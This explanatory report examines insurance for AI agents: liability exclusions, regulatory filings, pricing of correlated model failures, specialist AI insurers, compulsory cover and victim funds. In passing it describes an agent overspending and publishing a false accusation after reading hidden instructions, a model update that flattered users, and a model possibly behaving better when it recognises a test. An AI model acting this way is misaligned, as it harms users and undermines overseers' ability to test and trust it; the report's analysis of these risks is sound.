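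This helps a company that made a human mistake independent of the AI. A contractor who pours bad concrete should not lose cover because AI estimated the quantity. It helps much less when an AI agent does the harm. The company could argue that its carelessness in sharing a password harmed the clerk, but the password mattered only because the agent used it. Insurers can also avoid *Partridge* by writing exclusions that apply regardless of any other cause of the loss, though the ISO endorsements contain no such words.

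### Berkley's wider exclusion

In 2025, W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and officers', and fiduciary liability insurance. Fiduciary liability insurance covers people who manage employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints the text, which excludes claims based on or arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence".

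Berkley's exclusion matters more for AI agents than the ISO endorsements do, because most of the agents' mistakes cost money rather than hurt anyone. A travel company with an ISO endorsement on its general liability policy can still have errors and omissions cover for the customer's $1,500, but probably not if its errors and omissions policy has Berkley's exclusion.

The Berkley wording is also wider in other ways:

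- It covers AI use by "any person or entity". If a customer's own AI agent sent the travel company the wrong dates, and the company failed to notice, the exclusion could apply.
- It expressly includes promises made by a chatbot, so it would have removed cover for a claim like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada.
- It includes failure to adopt proper policies or training on AI, which prevents a company from presenting the problem as ordinary bad management.
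- It covers any system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That could include route planners and hotel pricing software, which businesses used long before chatbots.

CSIS notes that because the exclusion covers "alleged" use, the insurer can invoke it if a claimant merely asserts that AI was involved. A company could therefore lose its cover, or at least the legal defence its insurer would have paid for, if a customer wrongly blames AI for a human employee's mistake. Another insurer, Hamilton, limits its exclusion to generative AI but applies it to claims "in any way involving" the technology, according to *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* on Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent policyholders.

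### Filings and actual policies

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators before using it. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

When one of these filings is "in force", the insurer may use the wording in that state. An insurer can file the same wording in dozens of states without adding it to a single policy. Big "I" calls such filings a "back-pocket tool" that insurers may apply only to riskier customers. AIG, for instance, has sought permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so, according to CSIS.

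Regulators have mostly agreed to the exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked, and states approved more than 80% of requests, according to a report by The Information that PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* summarizes. Insuraviews, a company that analyzes filings, found that states had approved just over 41% and rejected fewer than 1%, but its data cover different filings, many of which were probably still pending. States' reasons for refusing included overly broad wording and poor definitions of AI.

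There is much less evidence about how many policies have changed. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO endorsements, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Gallagher says the endorsements have started to appear in general liability policies, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Filings also miss part of the market, because insurers that specialize in unusual risks, some of whom already exclude AI, generally don't have to file their policy wording.

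George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, predicted before the launch that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells insurance for the losses they remove, so he had an interest in predicting wide adoption. Competition could slow adoption, since a company that relies on AI can move to an insurer that doesn't exclude it. The exclusions affect the clerk or the travel company only if the endorsement is attached to the relevant policy.

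### What policyholders can argue

Courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguity against the insurer that wrote them. This would help the employee who used a chatbot to correct spelling, but it would do little for a company whose AI agent invented the whole accusation, because the exclusion clearly applies there.

The duty to defend gives policyholders a stronger argument. Policyholder Pulse explains that if any part of a lawsuit might fall within the policy, the insurer generally has to defend all of it. Suppose the clerk also claims that a manager at the company repeated the accusation by telephone. That claim might not arise out of AI, so the insurer might have to pay for the company's lawyer for the whole lawsuit and argue later about who pays the damages.

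Policyholders can also argue that an exclusion is so broad that it leaves them with almost no cover. The argument seems weak against the ISO endorsements today, since a hotel chain with CG 40 47 is still covered when a guest slips on a wet floor. It is much more persuasive for a company that sells AI agents and has Berkley's exclusion on its errors and omissions policy, because nearly any claim about its product would involve AI. A court might still ask why the company bought a policy that so clearly excluded its main business.

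Older policies offer another way to recover. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) argues that the new exclusions are a strong sign that existing policies cover AI. Insurers can reply that the exclusions only clarify what they always meant. PropertyCasualty360 also says the exclusions are meant to clarify, but adds that they will generally reduce cover. This could matter at renewal, because many states require insurers to warn customers about reductions, and a court may refuse to enforce an exclusion added without proper notice.

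Which year's policy applies depends on the type of insurance. Most general liability policies cover harm that happens while they are in force. If the AI agent posted the accusation in 2025, the company can use its 2025 policy even if the clerk sues in 2027. Errors and omissions, cyber, and directors' and officers' policies usually cover claims made while they are in force. An exclusion added in 2027 could therefore remove the travel company's cover for a booking that went wrong in 2026, unless the customer had already complained and the company had told its insurer.

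Companies can also negotiate before anything goes wrong. *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, an analysis by another law firm, Jones Day, suggests asking insurers to delete phrases such as "arising out of" and to make an exception for incidental use of AI. That exception would protect the employee with the spelling checker, but probably not a company that lets an AI agent handle all its bookings. Such a company may need insurance written specifically for AI.

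Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that as of July 2026 no leading court case had shown how judges would interpret the AI exclusions. *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, by the law firm Saxe Doernberger & Vita, lists whether harm by AI is an "occurrence" at all as an open question. *Hartford v. Instagram* bears on that question, but it concerned social media design, and the policy dispute did not involve an AI exclusion. McMullin expects the first major disputes to be over errors and omissions policies and directors' and officers' policies, where the exclusions are broadest and claims about AI are already common.

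## Can insurers price the risk of AI agents, and should cover be compulsory?

Insurers will sell policies for AI agents only if customers will pay a price that covers the claims. Insurers want records of past losses so that they can estimate future ones. They want policyholders' losses to occur independently, so that many premiums pay for a few claims. They also want customers to stay careful after buying cover, and they need to tell careful customers from careless ones before selling it.

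AI agents meet these conditions only partly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nevertheless think that by 2030 a large company could buy billions of dollars of cover for its AI agents, if insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells this kind of insurance and would benefit if others were as optimistic.

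### A price for 10,000 AI agents

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 AI agents, each of which makes 1,000 transactions a year. One transaction in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $500. The insurer can expect 1,000 mistakes a year, which cost $500,000 in total, or $50 per agent.

If the mistakes are independent, the total hardly changes from year to year. Chance alone would push it above about 1,080 mistakes only once in 200 years, so an insurer that charged $60 per agent could almost always pay its claims.

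Now suppose that all the agents run on the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that makes mistakes a hundred times more common. Losses would be $50 million in a year with the fault and $500,000 in a year without it. The expected annual loss is 99% of $500,000 plus 1% of $50 million, which comes to $995,000, or about $100 per agent. That is about twice the loss in a normal year, but premiums of $100 per agent would raise only $1 million, too little to cover a year with the fault.

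The insurer needs capital to pay the rest. Trout and colleagues note that regulators typically expect insurers to survive a year so bad that it should happen only once in 200 years, and this fault is more likely than that. Investors who provide the capital could lose it, so they want a return. If they want 8% a year on top of what the money earns while the insurer holds it, the premium rises to about $460 per agent. Most of that premium pays for keeping $45 million available, which the insurer should need in only one year out of 100.

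| Arrangement | Expected claims per agent | Claims in a once-in-200-years bad year | Premium per agent, before expenses and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are independent | $50 | $0.54 million | $50 |
| One model, with a 1% chance of a shared fault | $100 | $50 million | $460 |
| The same, but the policy pays at most $1,000 per agent a year | $60 | $10 million | $130 |
| Ten models with separate faults, each running a tenth of the agents | $100 | $5.5 million | $130 |

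The $1,000 limit hardly matters in an ordinary year, when only one or two agents in 10,000 make more than two mistakes. In the bad year the average agent makes ten, so its user loses $5,000 and gets $1,000 back. Excluding model faults would cut the premium to about $50, but the user would get nothing for those mistakes.

Spreading the agents over ten models lowers the price without reducing cover, because two models would fail in the same year less than once in 200 years. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. Selling more policies doesn't lower the price if the agents all use the same model. With 20,000 such agents, the bad year costs $100 million.

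Insurers can also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance. An insurer might pay the first $10 million of a year's claims and have a reinsurer pay the next $40 million. Reinsurers also cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which have nothing to do with model updates, so the same capital can back all of these risks and each costs less to cover. This works less well if the reinsurer covers fifty insurers whose customers all use the same three models. Cyber insurance has a similar weakness, and cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums on to reinsurers.

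### How likely is a shared fault?

Milder shared faults have already occurred. In 2025 OpenAI made a change to its GPT-4o model that caused it to flatter users and reinforce some people's delusions. The company withdrew the change about a week later. Researchers have also found a flaw in Salesforce's AI agents that could have exposed the customer records of every business using them. Trout and colleagues point out that many developers keep a second company's model as a backup and that providers fix flaws quickly. They know of no shared fault in AI agents that has yet caused a catastrophic loss.

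In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that this would cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports that premiums did not rise much afterwards. That is encouraging, but insurers coped partly because they had covered only a small share of the total loss, which was probably tens of billions of dollars in the United States.

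The hardest number to estimate in the invented example is the 1% yearly chance of the fault. If the true chance were 3%, the expected loss would be about $200 per agent instead of $100. Insurers would need a long time to learn from experience which figure is right. The probability of three years without a fault is 97% if the yearly chance is 1% and 91% if it is 3%, so a clean record over that period would barely help them tell.

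### Old losses and new software

Even ordinary mistakes are hard to count. Armilla, another company that sells AI insurance, cites researchers who found over 150 American lawsuits about AI incidents in five years. Trout and colleagues report about 800 suits by American consumers in 2025 alone. The two figures presumably count different things, but an insurer's estimate would depend heavily on which one it used. Many disputes also end in private settlements, and some mistakes go unnoticed because the AI agent's work looks plausible.

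The data also go out of date quickly. The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish on their own has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims come from software that few people still use. AIUC calculated that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about four and a half times a year, which implies an 80% fall in incidents per unit of use over the two years. The calculation would be a poor basis for pricing cover for an agent that books hotels, because it mixes press reports with AI companies' figures on content they removed. Trout and colleagues concede that it can't support strong conclusions.

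The largest claims are growing. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, has sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in AI search results.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely more on testing. An insurer could have an AI agent make 100,000 simulated bookings and count the mistakes, then estimate losses by multiplying the error rate by the typical cost of a mistake and by how much the customer uses the agent. It could also hire people to attack the agent to see how large a loss they can cause. Unlike past claims, such tests cover the current version of the agent with the customer's own settings. The estimates are still imprecise, because ten mistakes in 100,000 bookings would be consistent with a true rate anywhere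 from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, a possibility that the UK's AI Security Institute could not rule out for newer Claude models.

Insurers have priced a dangerous technology with very little data before. The first insurers of American nuclear power plants had almost no accidents to study, but they estimated that a serious one would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. A government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

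Insurers do much worse with risks they have not thought of. Trout compares two kinds of insurance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Life insurers had modeled pandemics for years and came through fairly well. Insurers covering businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and paid heavily. The equivalent for AI agents would be a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated.

### Careful and careless customers

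Suppose half of the 10,000 users are careful and cause expected losses of $25 each, while the other half are careless and cause $75. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone $50. If the careful users drop their cover because of the price, the insurer has to charge the rest $75. Economists call this adverse selection, and in a bad case it can destroy a market.

AI systems seem to differ greatly, and insurers don't seem to see the differences. Researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability got very different results, apparently because some AI companies had much better safeguards. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of insurers take on large or unusual risks, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. But in another, only one business in five said it had mature controls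 over autonomous AI agents. The surveys covered different companies, and underwriters may have chosen to insure those that manage AI risk better, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once somebody else pays for the consequences. It affects the people who configure an AI agent but not the software, which makes as many mistakes with insurance as without. For example, a user with full cover for overspending has little reason to set a hard limit of $400, but a $200 deductible would give them a reason to do so.

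Insurers can inspect a large customer's systems and refuse to pay if the customer has switched off a promised safeguard. Trout finds that insurers rarely make this effort for consumers, because there are too many consumers and each policy is too small. A $50 premium, for example, would not pay for an engineer to check a household's AI agent.

### Policies written for AI agents

The insurance on sale is for businesses. Armilla issues policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, including Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex. It introduced its AI liability policy in April 2025 and says it was the first of its kind. The policy pays when an AI system underperforms, which is a much simpler trigger than the "occurrence" in a general liability policy. In January 2026, Armilla raised its maximum payout to $25 million per company and expanded its cover for AI agents (Armilla, 2026).

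According to Agent Insured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*, Armilla tests systems before it insures them and doesn't accept medical diagnosis or mental health applications. Since February 2026, customers have been able to combine its policy with Chaucer's cyber and errors-and-omissions insurance. Armilla says rules set in advance determine which policy pays. This should prevent some disputes when an AI agent's mistake could fall under more than one policy.

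The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) started in 2025 with $15 million from investors. Rune Kvist, formerly of Anthropic, leads AIUC, which insures companies that sell AI agents and those companies' customers. It advertises cover of up to $50 million (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). The price depends on how well the AI agent does in an audit, according to Reinsurance News. In February 2026 AIUC insured ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, against data leaks and against financial losses from invented answers (TBPN Digest, *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*, 2026).

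Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered a narrower product since 2018. It insures AI developers that guarantee their software's performance, and pays if the software misses an agreed target, such as a maximum error rate. HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, began selling AI liability insurance to small American businesses in March 2026, according to Insure Your Agent, a website about this market. The site lists Apollo, Atrium and QBE as the backers of Testudo, which entered the market in January. Other insurers have written AI into their existing policies. CFC, for example, now mentions it expressly in some cyber, professional liability and technology policies, Rosanes reports.

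Prices don't look extreme so far. Agent Insured estimates that a medium-sized company pays between $15,000 and $45,000 a year for $5 million of cover, which is 0.3% to 0.9% of the limit. Trout gives 0.3% to 3% as the usual range for technology errors and omissions insurance. It is harder to judge what buyers get for the money, because outsiders will lack market-wide figures on how many claims these policies have paid until insurers report AI cover separately, as American insurers already do for cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues want regulators to require separate reporting.

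A travel company with such a policy might be covered when a customer claims the $1,500 overspend, unless its deductible is larger. The hotel guest who uses an AI agent at home gains much less from a provider's liability policy. Some providers' terms cap their liability, so a provider with $50 million of liability insurance could still refuse the guest a refund.

A provider could instead buy one policy that refunds all its users for purchases above a recorded limit. In the earlier example with a million users, the refunds would cost $3 a user each year, and the insurer would have to audit only one company. But all those users would depend on the same software, so a single fault could affect them all.

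### Do insurers make anyone safer?

Insurers could help prevent mistakes as well as pay for them. Trout and colleagues mention a safety rule under which an AI agent may do at most two of three things: read material from outsiders, see private data, and send messages or make important changes. The agent that booked the suite broke this rule because it read travel sites, had the user's card and mailbox, and could buy and post without asking. An insurer could refuse to cover it until somebody removed one of those powers, for instance by requiring the user to approve each purchase. That would stop most hidden instructions from costing anyone money.

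AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, requires specific safeguards against invented answers, and a system must pass tests every quarter to stay certified. ISO 42001, the better-known international standard for managing AI, contains no mention of invented answers and sets no minimum scores. This makes AIUC-1 more useful to an underwriter but more work for the customer, and AIUC revises it every quarter. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that three of them work for AIUC.

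They argue that insurers have better incentives than ordinary auditors because an insurer that overlooks a problem has to pay for it. This is a good reason to trust the insurers behind AIUC's policies, but a weaker reason to trust AIUC itself, which profits from certificates as well as insurance.

Insurers' record of making other industries safer is mixed. Anesthesia is the best example of success. In the 1980s American anesthesiologists began to study insurers' malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted these. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training surely contributed too, but many specialists give this work much of the credit. The insurers' effect is easier to isolate in car insurance. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let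 their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started.

Cyber insurers have persuaded many businesses to require a second proof of identity at login. In a German survey, cyber losses at insured companies rose about 70% over four years, while losses in the economy as a whole rose about 250%. Some of that difference may be because insurers chose careful customers.

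Trout also reports findings less favorable to insurers. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers sometimes reduce claims by hiring lawyers who hide damaging facts about a breach, so nobody learns from it. Another researcher found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly teach them how to avoid lawsuits. An insurer of hiring software could do the same, and applicants like Derek Mobley would be no better off. Ransomware insurance can encourage crime, since criminals expect an insured victim to pay.

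Competition makes this worse. An insurer that pays for safety research can lose the customers it has made safer to a rival that did no research and charges less. Insurers can also avoid the effort completely by excluding AI from their cover, which CSIS calls regulating "by withdrawal".

On this evidence, insurers are most likely to improve the AI agents of large companies, where a single policy justifies the cost of an inspection and a mistake would be expensive. They will probably do little to reduce small, frequent losses. Studies of pollution insurance support this. Insurance seems to have reduced disasters such as leaking storage tanks, but it did little to reduce routine pollution and may have made it worse.

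### Cars and compulsory insurance

Almost every US state requires drivers to have liability insurance, because any driver can injure a stranger and many could not pay for the injuries. California requires cover of at least $30,000 for one injured person. In Britain, motor insurers also fund a body that compensates people hurt by uninsured or unidentified drivers.

A similar rule for AI agents would help victims when the defendant has no money, for example when a two-person company's agent deletes a customer's files. It would also make hidden risks partly visible in subscription prices. A provider that lets its software publish accusations without asking would have to pay a higher premium, and would pass some of that on to users. Most users would find prices easier to compare than test results.

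But compulsory insurance would do little for the clerk. The clerk's problem is that no defendant is liable, and insurance doesn't change that. The European Parliament recognized this in 2020, when it proposed both strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems. Trout also prefers strict liability, because insurers then gain less from legal maneuvering and more from preventing harm.

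The cost would fall hardest on small providers. A developer who sells an AI agent for $20 a month would need between 63 and 188 subscribers just to pay for insurance at $15,000 to $45,000 a year. A legislature could require less cover from small companies, but their software can do as much damage to one person as anyone else's.

Compulsory cover would also let insurers decide who may sell an AI agent, since a provider that nobody would insure would have to close. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers suddenly stopped covering terrorism. Banks required such cover for loans, so construction projects stalled until the US government agreed to share the losses. If cover for AI agents were compulsory, a similar withdrawal by insurers could amount to a ban on selling them. Compulsory cover doesn't reliably make people careful, either. Trout cites research that found strong evidence of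 moral hazard among insured drivers.

Trout supports compulsory insurance for AI but advises against a broad version, in which many developers and deployers would each need about $100 million of cover. The largest companies would meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Outside insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and would then wait for claims before studying the risk. Trout gives this advice even though AIUC, Trout's employer, would probably gain many customers from a broad mandate.

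Some businesses may have to buy insurance even if no law requires it. Armilla advertises to companies whose customers demand proof of AI cover before signing a contract. A hotel chain could demand the same from the supplier of its AI booking agent. That would protect the chain, which can negotiate, but not the people its agent deals with.

### Insuring a catastrophe

Trout instead wants a narrow mandate with very high limits. A few developers of the most advanced models would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and could not use their own subsidiaries to provide it. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), gives the main reason. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it careful enough about disasters that would cost more than that.

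The model is nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactors insurable by dividing the cost of an accident into layers:

1. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million.
2. All the reactor operators together pay about the next $13 billion.
3. The government stands behind the rest, though Congress would have to decide how to compensate the victims.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the act limits the industry's liability to the insurance available to it. This limit made private companies willing to build reactors, but left the public with part of the risk. The second layer gives every operator a reason to care about safety at every other plant. American operators also own a mutual that insures them, and some of its safety rules are stricter than an ordinary insurer's would be.

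The comparison is limited because an AI agent might do its damage in thousands of small transactions, whereas a reactor accident happens at a known place and investigators can measure the radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what would count as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of harm would require.

Insurers also seem unlikely to take part voluntarily. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. They would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage AI companies to form a mutual, and would threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the companies didn't. A mutual could draw on the developers' own engineers, but it would also put competitors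 in charge of judging each other. Trout admits that an insurer covering the whole industry may even prefer to keep the standard low where courts measure negligence by what is normal in the industry.

Trout and colleagues expect governments to carry most of any loss above roughly $50 billion, whatever the law says, because they could hardly refuse to help. Agreeing to this in advance would let a government demand premiums and safety measures in return. Trout and colleagues also want officials and insurers to start modeling AI disasters now, as a UK House of Commons committee has recommended. The modeling would be useful even without a mandate, because insurers cope much better with disasters they have already imagined.

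### A fund for victims

A compensation fund could pay people like the clerk without requiring them to find a careless defendant. The United States has such a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The EU's new product liability directive lets member states create funds for victims who have nobody to sue or whose defendant is insolvent, preferably without public money. A fund under the directive would not replace the clerk's lost wages, which the directive doesn't cover.

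For the 10,000 agents in the pricing example, a levy of ten cents per transaction would raise $1 million a year, almost exactly the expected loss. But the fund would have the same problem as the insurer. It would save about $500,000 in an ordinary year, so it would take a century to save the $50 million needed for one bad year. If the fault came in the fifth year, the fund would have to borrow from the government or pay victims about six cents for each dollar they lost.

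A flat levy also charges careful and careless providers the same amount. Trout makes this criticism of the American fund for oil spills, which depends mainly on a tax on each barrel, and thinks such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation. One remedy is for the fund to pay the clerk's $6,000 at once and then sue the provider if it was careless. The fund would have the lawyers and the time for that lawsuit, and after a few hundred similar claims it would also have the loss data insurers lack.
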